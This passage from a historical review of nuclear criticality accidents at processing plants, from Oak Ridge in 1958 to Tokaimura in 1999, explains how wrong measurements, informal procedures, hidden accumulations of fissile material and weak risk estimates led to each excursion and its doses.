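- **An operator beside the drum.** His job was to watch the liquid for anything unusual.

When the operators opened the drain, the tank of uranium solution emptied first because of the pipe layout. The solution flowed into the drum for about 15 minutes. The man watching it had six years' experience and knew the distinctive yellow of concentrated uranium solution, but he did not stop the flow. McLaughlin and colleagues say the reason is unknown. At about 14.05 he noticed yellow-brown fumes, stepped back and saw a blue flash.

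The drum then held about 56 litres of solution, 23 centimetres deep, with 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235. Another 0.4 kilograms flowed in, along with the test water. The extra liquid raised the reactivity for about 11 minutes by making the shallow layer deeper and more compact. After that, dilution lowered the reactivity more than the change in shape raised it, and the reaction stopped about 20 minutes after it began.

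Eight people received doses of 461, 428, 413, 341, 298, 86.5, 86.5 and 28.8 rem. The operator at the drum received the highest dose and, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, was within two metres of the drum. Two of the others ran for an exit that took them closer to it. All eight left hospital within about six weeks. Y-12's *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident* describes how one survivor, Bill Clark, toured the plant again nearly 65 years later.

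The foreman would have discovered the mistake if he had glanced at the level gauges. He did not look because he trusted a log that was accurate but out of date. A note about the leak at 5.00 would have given him a reason to check. Union Carbide Nuclear Company recommended more formal communication between shifts.

Lack of training is a weaker explanation. All the operators and foremen involved had attended a safety session that February or March, which covered how to recognise a very similar accident. The session may have helped them leave quickly when the alarm sounded, but it did not lead anyone to question the drum.

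The company, unaware of Mayak's accident in 1957, believed this was the first criticality accident in a uranium processing plant.

### Tomsk-7, 30 January 1963: a tenfold error

The Siberian Chemical Combine at Tomsk-7 dissolved dry waste in nitric acid to recover the uranium in it. The dissolving vessels were too wide for their shape alone to prevent a chain reaction, so the plant limited the uranium in each one to 400 grams. Operators calculated how much uranium the waste contained from its weight and a laboratory analysis, and the plant had no other way to enforce the limit if the analysis was wrong.

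The laboratory could report results as grams of uranium per kilogram of waste or as a fraction of the total mass. On 30 January two containers arrived with a mass fraction of about 0.18, which is 180 grams per kilogram. The shift supervisor wrote 18 grams per kilogram in the work orders.

An operator loaded two kilograms from one container and five from the other. According to the work order, this was 7 × 18 = 126 grams of uranium, but the true amount was 7 × 180 = 1,260 grams. This first batch was more than three times the limit but did not become critical.

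After a shift change, another operator finished dissolving the batch, moved the solution to a collection vessel and took a sample. He telephoned the laboratory for the result, which should have been ten times what he expected. The laboratory mistakenly gave him the result for a different vessel, whose solution happened to be a tenth as concentrated, so the figure matched the incorrect work order.

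McLaughlin and colleagues call this an unfortunate coincidence, though it may not have been very unlikely. If most vessels on the line were within their limits, a result for the wrong vessel would usually have looked normal.

The plant allowed staff to reuse weak solution to dissolve the next batch, provided the total stayed below 400 grams. The second shift's supervisor reused the solution, relying on the telephoned result.

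| | Uranium according to the records | Actual uranium |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 126 g | 1,260 g |
| Second batch | About 126 g | About 1,255 g |
| Both batches together | About 250 g | About 2,515 g |

Operators filtered the combined solution, ten litres at a time, into a collection vessel 39 centimetres across. The solution in the vessel became critical at 18.10. Eight weaker excursions followed over about ten hours, as solution that the earlier bursts had pushed into the pipes drained back and cooled. Staff ended the excursions by draining some of the solution into five-litre containers. Four people ten metres away received 6 to 17 rad.

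Sampling the first batch was the right check, but it failed because the operator received the result for another vessel. Mayak's laboratory made the same kind of mistake by telephone in 1965. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that important data should always be passed on in writing. This practice might have caught the second error at Tomsk-7, but the first was already in writing. Using one unit for every result would have removed the need for conversion. Union Carbide had also warned in 1958 against relying on any single analysis to limit a batch when material moves from vessels whose shape keeps them safe to vessels that depend on rules for safety.

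### Wood River Junction, 24 July 1964: the wrong bottle

United Nuclear Corporation's plant at Wood River Junction had been recovering highly enriched uranium from scrap for four months. It used trichloroethane, a heavy solvent, to remove traces of other organic liquids from its uranium solution, but the solvent also picked up a little uranium. The designers had expected each charge of solvent to last at least six months, but each lasted about a week. Operators recovered the uranium from the spent solvent by shaking it with sodium carbonate in 11-litre bottles. The bottles were five inches wide, narrow enough to be safe, but each weighed 30 to 40 pounds (14 to 18 kilograms).

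On 16 July an operator asked to use a tank with an electric stirrer instead. The tank was 18 inches (46 cm) wide and meant for mixing sodium carbonate. His supervisor agreed, provided the solvent contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium, according to the company's own investigation, *Nuclear Incident at United Nuclear Corporation* (Allison, Shapiro and colleagues, 1964). At that limit, a full bottle would hold about 11 grams of uranium. The supervisor analysed samples from the first five bottles himself.

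A second supervisor objected to the new method but later accepted it. The third supervisor and the plant superintendent did not know about it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed the plant, had not approved washing the solvent by any method.

A week later, staff dismantled a blocked evaporator and found it plugged with uranium crystals. They dissolved the crystals with steam and put the concentrated solution into the same kind of 11-litre bottles, which had never held anything so strong. One operator labelled his bottle as concentrated liquor from the evaporator and put yellow rope around it. The superintendent directed much of the clean-out, so he knew about the concentrated solution, but he did not know that operators had begun emptying such bottles into a wide tank.

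The next evening Robert Peabody, a 37-year-old operator, asked his supervisor whether he should wash some solvent, and the supervisor said there was no need. Peabody decided to wash it anyway, or perhaps just wanted an empty bottle. He took the bottle of concentrated solution by mistake, carried it to the third floor and poured it into the tank.

The bottle would have felt about as heavy as one full of solvent, and used solvent was also yellow. The label was a paper tag held on by a rubber band, because adhesive labels had not survived the damp. Investigators found the tag on the floor near the cart he had used. It is unclear whether he had read it.

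Nakache and Shapiro calculated in *The Nuclear Aspects of the Accidental Criticality at Wood River Junction* (1964) that the bottle held about 2.8 kilograms of uranium, roughly 250 times what the 800-ppm limit allowed. The tank already contained 41 litres of sodium carbonate solution. When Peabody had poured in nearly all of the uranium, a burst of about 10¹⁷ fissions threw about ten litres out of the tank, some of it onto him. He received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later.

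The stirrer kept running and distorted the surface of the remaining liquid, which made the shape less compact and probably left the tank about a dollar below critical. An hour and three-quarters after the accident, the superintendent and a supervisor went in to drain it. The superintendent lifted out the bottle, switched off the stirrer and left the room. As the surface flattened, the reactivity rose by about $2.50, causing a second excursion about a quarter the size of the first.

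Neither man noticed the second excursion, because the alarm was still sounding from the first. The supervisor, standing in the doorway, received about 100 rad. The superintendent had just started down the stairs, where a wall partly shielded him, and received about 60 rad. They kept draining the tank. When the pipe clogged, the superintendent went back up and restarted the stirrer, which cleared the blockage and made the tank less reactive.

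The company's August report concluded that the tank had still been critical, at about a kilowatt, when the superintendent walked in, and did not identify the second excursion. By November, Nakache and Shapiro had revised that conclusion. Coins from the superintendent's pocket and foils in both men's badges showed that neutrons had reached them, and their doses were too high for what they said they had done.

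Testing the bottle before pouring it would have prevented Peabody's death. The supervisor had done this on the first day, but the 800-ppm limit was informal and nobody tested this bottle. A licence application could have stopped the practice earlier by prompting a safety specialist to ask what would happen if someone poured the wrong bottle into such a wide tank. The regulator had not visited the plant since it opened.

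Allison and colleagues concluded that training was adequate and that the plant's controls would have prevented the accident if everyone had treated them as mandatory. But they found that the written procedures did not forbid operations they didn't mention, so an operator could start a new operation with only a supervisor's agreement.

### Tomsk-7, 13 December 1978: four ingots in one container

The Tomsk-7 accident of 1978 was the only plant accident that involved solid metal. Operators moved plutonium ingots between gloveboxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves) and stored them in cylindrical containers. Each container had a cadmium lining and a thick plastic shell, which let so few neutrons pass between containers that staff could safely put any number of them side by side.

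A single container, however, had room for more than a critical mass. The general limit was two ingots totaling no more than four kilograms, and the limit in the glovebox where the accident happened was one ingot. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the plant assumed that its operators were too skilled and disciplined to load more than twice the general limit.

On 13 December one operator had written instructions to move several ingots in and out of this glovebox. Under pressure to finish quickly, he asked a colleague to help, although the rules forbade operators to take on each other's tasks. He told the colleague to send two finished ingots to the next glovebox and replace them with two new ones. The colleague, who had no written instructions, instead put a third ingot into a container that already held one, and brought in a single new ingot to take its place.

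The first operator came back and assumed his colleague had done what he asked. He picked up the two finished ingots, thinking they were the new ones, and put them into the container that already held two. As he was placing the fourth ingot, he saw a flash and felt heat on his hands and arms. The four ingots weighed 10.68 kilograms, more than two and a half times the general limit.

The burst ended at once as the metal expanded and the last ingot came out. Either he pulled it away or the expansion threw it out. He received about 250 rad to his body and more than 2,000 to his hands and arms. Surgeons amputated both arms up to the elbow, and his eyesight later deteriorated. Seven other people received between 5 and 60 rad.

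Looking into the container would have revealed the mistake, but it may have stood behind others and been hard to see into. The first operator also ignored the one-ingot limit, since his two ingots would have exceeded it even in an empty container. The colleague's mistake alone would have left two ingots in the container, and the first operator's alone would have left three. Neither number was likely to be enough for criticality, because the container stayed subcritical with three ingots until the first operator added the fourth. A container with room for only two ingots would have kept the operators from putting in four, whatever they believed was inside.

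## Los Alamos, Windscale, Idaho and Novosibirsk: fissile material in an unknown state

A criticality calculation depends on the amount, concentration and shape of the uranium or plutonium in a vessel, and on what is next to it. If any of these inputs is wrong, the result does not apply to the real vessel, even if the calculation is done correctly. At Oak Ridge, Tomsk and Wood River Junction, people had put the wrong material, or too much material, into a container. In the four accidents below, the material collected or changed form inside the equipment, and the staff did not know its physical state.

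| Accident | What staff expected | What the equipment contained |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1958 | Very weak plutonium solution | 3.1 kg of plutonium in a floating layer of solvent |
| Windscale, 1970 | One 300 g batch of plutonium passing through an empty vessel | That batch and about 2.15 kg of plutonium in trapped solvent |
| Idaho, 1978 | Less than 1 kg of uranium in a column | About 10 kg |
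| Novosibirsk, 1997 | Used etching solution in tanks 100 mm thick | 24.4 kg of uranium in tanks up to 132 mm thick |

### Los Alamos, 30 December 1958

One part of the Los Alamos plutonium plant recovered plutonium from slag, crucibles and other residues that contained little of it. The solutions there normally held less than 0.1 grams of plutonium per litre. At the end of December 1958, staff interrupted the usual flow for the annual inventory of the plutonium left in each vessel.

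According to McLaughlin and colleagues' reconstruction, staff then washed some unexpected plutonium-rich solids, which they should have handled separately, out of two vessels into a larger one. They drew off most of the watery solution and moved the remaining 200 litres, including nitric acid from the washing, into a tank one metre across, which already held 295 litres of an emulsion. An alkali had kept the solvent and water in this emulsion from separating. The acid probably broke the emulsion, and the solvent rose to the top with nearly all the plutonium.

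The tank held 330 litres of watery solution at the bottom, containing 60 grams of plutonium, and 160 litres of solvent above it, containing 3.1 kilograms. At the usual concentration, the whole tank would have held less than 50 grams of plutonium. The solvent layer was 203 millimetres thick and would have become critical at 210 millimetres.

At 16.35, near the end of the last working day before the New Year holiday, an operator was looking into the tank through a sight glass when the stirrer started. It pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the middle of the solvent layer, which went past prompt critical in about a second. Within about three seconds the stirrer had mixed the two layers into a liquid that averaged less than 7 grams of plutonium per litre, too little to become critical in any quantity.

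The burst produced 1.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions and shifted the tank about a centimetre on its supports. The operator's upper body received roughly 12,000 rem, and he died 36 hours later. Two other people received 134 and 53 rem and apparently suffered no ill effects.

The laboratory's criticality safety committee had reviewed the whole plutonium area about a month before the accident. The laboratory was already planning to replace the large vessels with pipes 15 centimetres wide, and expected this to take six to eight months. It considered its existing rules acceptable in the meantime because they had worked for more than seven years. After the accident, it bought and installed the pipes before restarting, and the shutdown lasted about six weeks.

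### Windscale, 24 August 1970

Part of the Windscale works in north-west England recovered plutonium from scrap. Staff dissolved about 300 grams of plutonium at a time, roughly half the smallest amount that can become critical in solution. They then adjusted the solution to 6 or 7 grams per litre, which is too dilute to become critical in any quantity. A vacuum lifted each 50-litre batch into a closed transfer vessel 61 centimetres across. When the vacuum was released, the batch drained through a pipe into the next vessel. On these figures, both the mass and the concentration of plutonium in the transfer vessel were too low for it to become critical.

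The drainpipe dipped 7.6 metres and came back up, forming a U-shaped trap like the one under a sink. The designers had included it to stop liquid from flowing back and spreading contamination, but it also held back any liquid lighter than the solution. The solution weighed 1.3 kilograms per litre and the plant's solvent 0.96. A column of solution 7.6 metres high on the far side of the trap therefore balanced a column of solvent 7.6 × 1.3 ÷ 0.96 = 10.3 metres high on the near side. The transfer vessel was not high enough for the solvent to reach that level and flow through, so the solvent floated in the vessel while each batch of heavier solution drained away beneath it.

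Nobody established where the solvent had come from, but some of the liquids that the plant recycled carried traces of it. It was a mixture of tributyl phosphate and kerosene, which the plant used later in the process to extract plutonium from nitric acid. In the transfer vessel, it extracted some plutonium from every batch. Evans (1984), in *A Review of Criticality Incidents within the European Community*, reports a calculation that as few as 18 batches, contributing an average of about 120 grams each, could have brought 40 litres of solvent to the 55 grams per litre that investigators later found. Regular washing with acid probably removed some of the plutonium but left the solvent behind, so the concentration may have risen and fallen several times over a year or two.

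The vessel became critical only for a few seconds, at the end of a transfer. Daniels, Howells and Hughes describe in *Criticality Incident-August 24, 1970, Windscale Works* how investigators found the reason by watching a transparent replica. While the vessel was filling, a jet of weak solution fell through the solvent and made a hole in the middle of the plutonium-rich layer, which lowered k. The jet also created a band of emulsion about five centimetres thick where the two liquids met. When the flow stopped, the hole closed at once, but the emulsion took another five to ten seconds to separate.

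During those seconds the vessel was at its most reactive. McLaughlin and colleagues cite computer simulations that put its reactivity about $5 higher than during filling and $10 to $15 higher than after the liquids had separated. For plutonium, $10 to $15 is a difference of only 0.02 to 0.03 in k. The last batch had probably added about 30 grams of plutonium to the solvent, just enough to make the vessel slightly supercritical at its peak. The reaction ended because the emulsion separated. The roughly 10¹⁵ fissions were too few to stop it by heating the liquid or filling it with gas.

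The alarm sounded at 18.15, and the two people in the plant left promptly. One received about 2 rad and the other less than 1. The investigators soon identified the vessel, but not the cause. Solution that had drained from it contained fission products but was much too dilute to have gone critical. They feared that the vessel held tens of kilograms of solid plutonium and that any disturbance might set off a larger burst. They cut a hole through the concrete roof, opened the vacuum line and lowered a miniature lamp and a viewing tube down it. They saw liquid in a vessel that should have been empty. An electrical probe gave the first hint that the liquid was not a watery solution, and they siphoned it out about 2.5 litres at a time.

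Later studies modelled the accident in more detail. In *Steady-state analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident*, Daniels, Williams and Eaton simulated the two liquids and the emulsion between them. *Transient analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident* found that the size of the emulsion's droplets made little difference to the number of fissions.

### Idaho, 17 October 1978

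The Idaho Chemical Processing Plant recovered highly enriched uranium from spent reactor fuel, including fuel from US Navy ships. The accident happened in the second of two tall columns. In the first, a solvent drew uranium out of a water-based solution and left most of the fission products behind. In the second, another water-based solution, called the scrub, washed the remaining fission products out of the solvent.

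The scrub contained aluminium nitrate, which keeps uranium in the solvent. Without nitric acid, uranium is 13 times as concentrated in the solvent as in the water at 1 mole of aluminium nitrate per litre. At 0.5 moles the ratio is 1.2, and with no aluminium nitrate it is 0.003. The plant was supposed to use 0.75 moles per litre. Used scrub went back to the first column, where the solvent picked up its uranium and carried it back to the second column. Normally very little uranium went round this loop, but if the scrub became too weak, much more did, and it accumulated because new uranium kept arriving.

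A valve had been leaking water into the tank where staff prepared the scrub for about a month. The aluminium nitrate fell from 0.7 moles per litre on 15 September to 0.50 on 26 September, 0.31 on 1 October and 0.08 on 17 October. Several checks could have revealed this:

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Density alarm on the preparation tank | It was out of order |
| Density alarm on the tank that fed the column | It was on the plant's drawings, but nobody had installed it |
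| Chart recorder showing the level in the preparation tank | It ran out of paper on 29 September, and nobody replaced it until after the accident |
| Sampling of the scrub | Staff skipped it, and the outdated procedure in use on the plant floor did not require it |
| Volume transferred to the feed tank | It was more than the preparation tank should have contained, but nobody noticed |

The recorder would have helped little even with paper in it, because the level rose so slowly that the change was visible only on a chart covering several days.

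By the evening of 17 October, the wide base of the second column was barely supercritical, with k at about 1.00004. *ICPP Criticality Event of October 17, 1978* (1980), an article adapted from the official investigation, explains that rising temperature lowered k while incoming uranium raised it. For about 25 minutes the two effects nearly balanced, and power grew slowly. Then the operator, who was having trouble controlling the column, lowered a control pressure. This probably let richer solution flow down into the base, and power rose sharply. When the alarms went off, he shut the feeds but left the column's mixing mechanism running, which probably ended the reaction.

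The accident produced 2.7 × 10¹⁸ fissions, about 18 times as many as the fatal burst at Los Alamos. Nobody received a significant dose, because the column stood in a heavily shielded cell. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the column contained about 10 kilograms of uranium. Allied Chemical, which ran the plant, calculated 8.67 kilograms from the liquids it later removed (*Recovery of ICPP from Criticality Event of October 17, 1978*, 1979).

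The plant's 1974 safety analysis, completed four years earlier, identified weak scrub as a possible cause of criticality, but wrongly included the condition that the scrub also had to stop flowing. The scrub was running when the accident happened. The analysis led to no limits that would have kept staff from using weak scrub, and it contained no instructions for operators on what to do if an alarm sounded.

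One cause McLaughlin and colleagues list is that the evaluation had focused too much on "the physics of subcriticality" and too little on assessing risk. The mistake in 1974 was about which faults in the plant could fill the column with uranium, so better neutron calculations would not have corrected it. The investigators thought the probable cause was management's failure to maintain controls and instruments already known to be necessary. Almost all the supervisors and managers they interviewed knew that staff were not following procedures.

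### Novosibirsk, 15 May 1997

The Novosibirsk plant in Siberia made fuel rods from aluminium and uranium dioxide enriched to 90%. Before putting each rod in metal cladding, workers etched its surface by dipping it into alkali, water and nitric acid. This removed a little uranium dioxide, much of it as fine particles. A pump then sent the used liquids through about 100 metres of pipe to two tanks, each 3.5 metres high, 2 metres long and supposedly 100 millimetres thick.

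The tanks were meant to be safe because they were thin, so the plant had no way to measure uranium in the etching liquids and did not check the pipes or tanks for deposits. It also counted the whole building as one area in its annual inventory, so the small losses did not show up. The two tanks eventually held 24.4 kilograms of uranium. Staff emptied the etching liquids into them up to 300 times a year. At that rate, losing about 7 grams per transfer would have left that much uranium in the tanks over eleven years. The uranium settled as a slurry and partly hardened into a crust, as it had at Mayak in 1957.

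The regulator had approved the tanks for uranium enriched to no more than 36%. The plant switched to 90% in the mid-1980s without consulting the regulator, which still did not know in 1997. The tanks had also bulged. After the accident, engineers measured an average thickness of about 117 millimetres where the uranium had settled, and 132 millimetres at some points. The extra thickness reduced the share of neutrons that escaped. The design calculations had put the minimum critical mass at more than 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but the tanks became critical with about 17 kilograms.

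Staff evacuated the building when a criticality alarm sounded at 10.55 on 15 May. They pumped in a solution of boron, a neutron absorber, until the tanks were almost full, but the alarm sounded again that evening. Four more excursions followed before they stopped the reaction the next afternoon by circulating a concentrated lithium chloride solution through the tanks. The six excursions together produced only about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ fissions, and nobody received a significant dose.

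Even favourable geometry depends on a calculation that takes into account the tank's thickness and the uranium's enrichment, and both had changed at Novosibirsk.

### What staff could have measured

Preventing the Idaho accident would have taken the least imagination, because the plant had already identified the danger and the measurement that would reveal it. A sample taken on 27 September contained 0.47 moles of aluminium nitrate per litre, just low enough for the scrub to begin stripping uranium from the solvent. The laboratory did not analyse it for aluminium nitrate until after the accident three weeks later.

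In 1996, staff at Novosibirsk opened a small collecting vessel upstream of the two tanks and found a 5.5-kilogram deposit, a clue that the tanks might contain deposits too. Some of it was uranium enriched to only 36%, which the plant had not processed since about 1986, so the deposit had been forming for more than ten years. Staff dissolved it but did not look for others downstream, because the safety limits for the pipes and tanks did not require them to. They could have opened the tanks or measured their thickness from outside. After the accident, engineers built a gauge for this that was accurate to about 3%.

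At Los Alamos, a sample of the solvent taken before the stirrer started would have shown nearly 20 grams of plutonium per litre, about 200 times the usual concentration. Staff could have stopped on that result alone, without foreseeing that acid would split the emulsion or that a stirrer could thicken the layer. Solids were probably harder to sample, and the laboratory later improved its methods for doing so.

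Windscale was arguably the hardest of these accidents to foresee, but a neutron detector beside the transfer vessel would probably have shown that plutonium was collecting there, even if nobody could explain why. The investigators found that staff had broken none of the plant's criticality conditions. Evans, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, writes that the build-up of solvent "was not anticipated" and that there had been no sign of it in 15 years of operation. But nobody had looked where the solvent was collecting. After the accident, investigators drained 12 litres of solvent from the matching trap on the plant's other line, and found 7 litres containing 45 grams of plutonium per litre in another transfer vessel. The works later fitted neutron monitors to every vessel whose shape did not rule out criticality, and put drains in the traps.

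The position of a detector also matters. At Mayak in 1968, solvent that had collected plutonium was floating at the top of a tank, but the tank's neutron detectors were near the bottom.

People can also dismiss a correct reading. Evans describes an accident in 1960 at a research reactor in Saclay, France, where an operator began raising the water level with a neutron-absorbing plate still in the core. The neutron counts were too low and implied that the reactor would become critical at 902 millimetres of water instead of the usual 847. The operator suspected that something was absorbing neutrons but kept going. When the reactor shut down automatically, he treated it as a false alarm and made the instruments less sensitive. When another meter showed that power was rising, he assumed it was faulty and reset it to zero. By the time he understood what was happening and dumped the water, he had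 received a dose of 2 or 3 rem.

### Calculating the probability of an accident

Investigators had great difficulty explaining the Windscale accident even when they knew which vessel it had happened in. In their review, McLaughlin and colleagues consider this an excellent example of why it is impractical to calculate the probability of a criticality accident in a specific process.

McLaughlin, the review's first author, had already used Windscale to make this argument in *Process criticality accident likelihoods, consequences and emergency planning* (1992). He criticised probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident, estimate how often each failure occurs and combine the figures. He wrote that failure rates are very uncertain where people do the work by hand. He also objected to the cost. A trial on one of the hundreds of operations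 at the Los Alamos plutonium facility had cost about $20,000, not counting staff time, and he estimated a few million dollars for the whole facility. He thought the money would be better spent on measures such as putting more criticality specialists on the plant floor.

The accident record supports his doubts about the data. McLaughlin knew of eight process accidents in 45 years. After Russia disclosed its accidents, the known total through 1992 rose to 20, so an estimate of the worldwide rate based on the published cases would have been too low by a factor of 2.5.

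The Idaho accident shows how a risk estimate for a single process could have been too low. If an analyst had given each of four checks a one in ten chance of failing and treated the failures as independent, the estimated chance of all four failing together would have been one in 10,000. But poor maintenance and disregard for procedures affected several checks at once, so they were more likely to fail together. The 1974 analysis also mistakenly assumed that an accident required the scrub to be too weak and to stop flowing, which would have lowered the estimate further. If the scrub stopped flowing in only one of every hundred cases in which it was too weak, this mistake alone would make an accident look a hundred times less likely than it was.

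Yet the Idaho accident is also a good argument for analysing risk, and McLaughlin and colleagues criticise the plant for neglecting it. Someone estimating the chance that weak scrub would reach the column would have had to ask which instruments could detect it, how often they broke and how quickly anyone would notice. These questions are useful even if the resulting estimate is unreliable. The investigators found that the plant did not base its instrument maintenance on known failure rates, which a risk assessment also requires.

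Plants also have to judge probabilities, even if they don't calculate them. McLaughlin accepts that standards require plants to weigh the risk of an accident when they decide on alarms and emergency plans, and that likelihood is part of that risk. Los Alamos made such a judgement in 1958 when it decided to keep its large vessels for another six to eight months because its rules had worked for seven years. A simple calculation would have shown how weak that evidence was. A plant that averaged one accident every seven years would still have a 37% chance of going seven years without one, and about an 8% chance of having one in the next seven months.

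Windscale is still a serious reason not to rely on the final risk estimate. An analyst who had not thought of trapped solvent would have left it out and estimated too low a risk. So while a high estimate can justify action, a low one is weak evidence of safety unless someone has also checked what is in the vessels. McLaughlin's proposal to put more specialists on the plant floor could help if they inspect and measure the equipment as well as review the calculations.

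## Tokaimura, 1999: an unlicensed procedure and an accident ruled out in advance

A low estimate of risk can do harm if people rely on it and don't prepare for an accident. At a small uranium plant in Tokaimura, on the coast north-east of Tokyo, the regulator had agreed with the operating company, JCO, that a criticality accident was not credible. On 30 September 1999, workers caused one by pouring uranium solution into a tank that was too wide to hold it safely. Two of them died. The reaction continued for about twenty hours, partly because nobody had prepared to detect or stop it.

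JCO mainly processed uranium enriched to 5% or less for power reactors. The accident happened in a separate building that ran for only about two months a year and handled small amounts of more highly enriched uranium, mostly for the experimental reactor Joyo.

### The licensed process and the shortcuts

In September 1999 JCO was preparing about 16.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 18.8%, as a solution in nitric acid. The IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) explains that the government had licensed the building for such uranium in 1984, with a limit of 2.4 kilograms at a time. A batch of that size contains 0.45 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over half the smallest amount that can become critical in water, so it is safe in a vessel of any shape.

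Under the licence, workers were to dissolve uranium oxide powder in a dissolving tank, pump the solution into narrow storage columns and fill the shipping bottles from there. The building also had a precipitation tank, 45 centimetres across, for making a different product. Workers were supposed to put in one batch at a time and add ammonia to turn the dissolved uranium back into a solid.

| | Licensed process | JCO's revised procedure | 29–30 September 1999 |
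|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolving | Dissolving tank | Steel bucket | Steel bucket |
| Mixing and storage | Narrow columns | Narrow columns | Wide precipitation tank |
| Uranium in one place | 2.4 kg | Up to about 15 kg | 16.6 kg |
| Who agreed to it | The government | JCO alone | A production engineer |

Dissolving the powder in buckets saved about an hour, according to McLaughlin and colleagues. Accounts differ on when the practice began. A delegation of American specialists dates it to 1986, in a report that the US energy secretary sent to the American nuclear regulator (Richardson, 2000). *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (Clefs CEA, 2001), an article in the French atomic energy commission's magazine, dates it to 1993, when JCO began processing uranium of this enrichment. JCO later wrote the buckets into its own procedures, in November 1996 according to the IAEA.

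JCO did not ask the regulator, Japan's Science and Technology Agency, to approve the change. Clefs CEA reports that the company's safety group approved it, but the American delegation learned that nobody could find a record of the safety committee review the licence required. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the official Japanese inquiry, found that JCO did not require its safety chief or its chief nuclear fuel technician to approve revised manuals.

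Each bucket held only one batch, so the buckets were not especially dangerous. The mixing step was a bigger problem. JCO mixed its solution into uniform lots of about 40 litres, but a batch came to only about 6.5 litres, so the revised procedure allowed workers to collect six or seven batches in the storage columns and mix them by bubbling nitrogen through. This put about six times the permitted mass of uranium in one place, and only the shape of the columns kept it subcritical. Workers who followed the manual were already exceeding the mass limit, so moving the same lot to a different vessel may have seemed a minor change.

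They made that change on 29 September 1999. Filling bottles from the columns was awkward because the tap was only about ten centimetres above the floor. The precipitation tank was easier to empty and had a stirrer for mixing the batches. According to Clefs CEA, the supervisor asked a production engineer about using the tank, and the engineer saw no need to consult the managers responsible for safety. Company rules made this optional.

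### The seventh batch

Hisashi Ouchi, Masato Shinohara and Yutaka Yokokawa did the work. They dissolved each batch in a bucket, scooped the solution into a five-litre beaker and poured it through a funnel into the top of the tank. A 6.5-litre batch took two pours, according to a Kyoto University lecture on the accident. They finished four batches on 29 September, left the solution in the tank overnight and added two more the next morning.

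At about 10.35 Ouchi was holding the funnel while Shinohara, standing on the stairs beside the tank, poured the second beaker of the seventh batch. Yokokawa was at a desk a few metres away. They saw a blue flash, and the gamma-ray alarms went off.

Investigators later recovered 183 grams of uranium from the beaker, the amount in about half a litre of solution. The tank therefore held 45 litres (7 × 6.5 − 0.5) containing 16.6 kilograms of uranium (7 × 2.4 − 0.2), of which about 3.1 kilograms was uranium-235.

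### Why the tank became critical

Forty-five litres of solution fill a tank 45 centimetres across to a depth of about 28 centimetres. In a column 15 centimetres across, the width of the pipes Los Alamos installed after its 1958 accident, the same volume would stand about two and a half metres high. JCO's columns may have been slightly wider or narrower, but the same reasoning applies to any column narrow enough to stay subcritical when full.

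Physicists measure how easily neutrons escape from a cylinder with a quantity called geometric buckling, B². For a cylinder with nothing around it, the simplest version is:

B² = (2.405/r)² + (π/h)²

Here r is the radius of the liquid and h is its height. A higher B² means a larger share of the neutrons escapes. The first term depends only on the width of the vessel, and the second only on how full it is.

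| Batches | Depth in tank | B² in tank (per cm²) | Height in column | B² in column (per cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | 0.602 | 37 cm | 0.110 |
| 4 | 16 cm | 0.048 | 147 cm | 0.103 |
| 6 | 25 cm | 0.028 | 221 cm | 0.103 |
| Almost 7 | 28 cm | 0.024 | 255 cm | 0.103 |

One batch in the tank formed a layer so shallow that neutrons escaped from it even more easily than from the column. Adding batches to the column hardly changes its B², but each batch added to the tank made the liquid more compact, and by the seventh, the tank's B² was less than a quarter of the column's. The formula ignores reflectors and overstates how easily neutrons escape from thin layers and narrow columns, so the real contrast is smaller. But it explains why workers could safely put one batch in the tank but not seven.

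A jacket of cooling water about 2.5 centimetres thick surrounded the lower half of the tank to carry away the heat of the chemical reaction with ammonia. The water also acted as a reflector. Clefs CEA concludes that without it, 16.6 kilograms of uranium would not have been enough for criticality.

JCO's limits for the building included a maximum volume of 9.5 litres for solutions of uranium enriched to less than 20%. The precipitation tank could hold about 100 litres, so its safety depended on the mass limit alone. A 9.5-litre tank would have overflowed during the second batch. The Nuclear Safety Commission recommended that plants apply both a mass limit and a volume limit to such equipment.

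### Twenty hours

McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the first burst produced 4 to 8 × 10¹⁶ fissions. The burst did not damage the tank or throw out enough solution to end the reaction. The cooling water kept carrying heat away and reflecting neutrons, so the reaction settled at a lower power. The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute calculated a total of 2.5 × 10¹⁸ fissions, about half of them in the first 25 minutes. The rest produced an average of about 600 watts over the following 19 hours.

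The staff left their buildings promptly when the alarms sounded, but their assembly point was within range of the radiation. After about half an hour they moved to an administration building further away. JCO had no neutron detectors, and its gamma readings could not show whether the reaction was continuing, because fission products also emit gamma rays.

JCO took 44 minutes to report the accident to the Science and Technology Agency. The company did not tell the fire service that the emergency was nuclear, and the ambulance crew arrived without dosimeters.

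At about 12.30 JCO's site manager telephoned a neighbouring nuclear institute to ask for radiation instruments and people who could use them. Kanamori, a safety manager at the institute, took the call and describes it in *JCO Criticality Accident Termination Operation* (2010). JCO's first report to the village had mentioned a possible criticality accident, but there were also reports of an explosion. Most of the institute's experts thought a chemical explosion of uranium hexafluoride, a compound that such plants use, was more likely. They reasoned that JCO had established methods for preventing criticality, and that uranium plants had reported very few criticality accidents.

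When Kanamori reached the site that afternoon, more than 100 people were still there and did not know what to do. JCO could not give him a suitable drawing of the tank and its pipes, so he and the company's staff sketched one by hand.

The first neutron measurements at the site boundary came at about 17.05, six and a half hours after the accident. They peaked at around 4 millisieverts an hour, which meant that the reaction was still going. (A millisievert is a tenth of a rem.)

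Specialists then calculated with computer models that draining the cooling jacket might stop the reaction. The pump and valves were outside the building, but the radiation there was so strong that each team of JCO workers could stay only two or three minutes. The first team went in at 02.35 to take photographs. Later teams closed the feed valve and opened the drain, but little water came out. They broke the pipe, and the power fell to about a quarter of its previous level and stayed there. At about 06.15 they forced out the remaining water with argon gas, and by 06.30 the neutron level was too low to detect.

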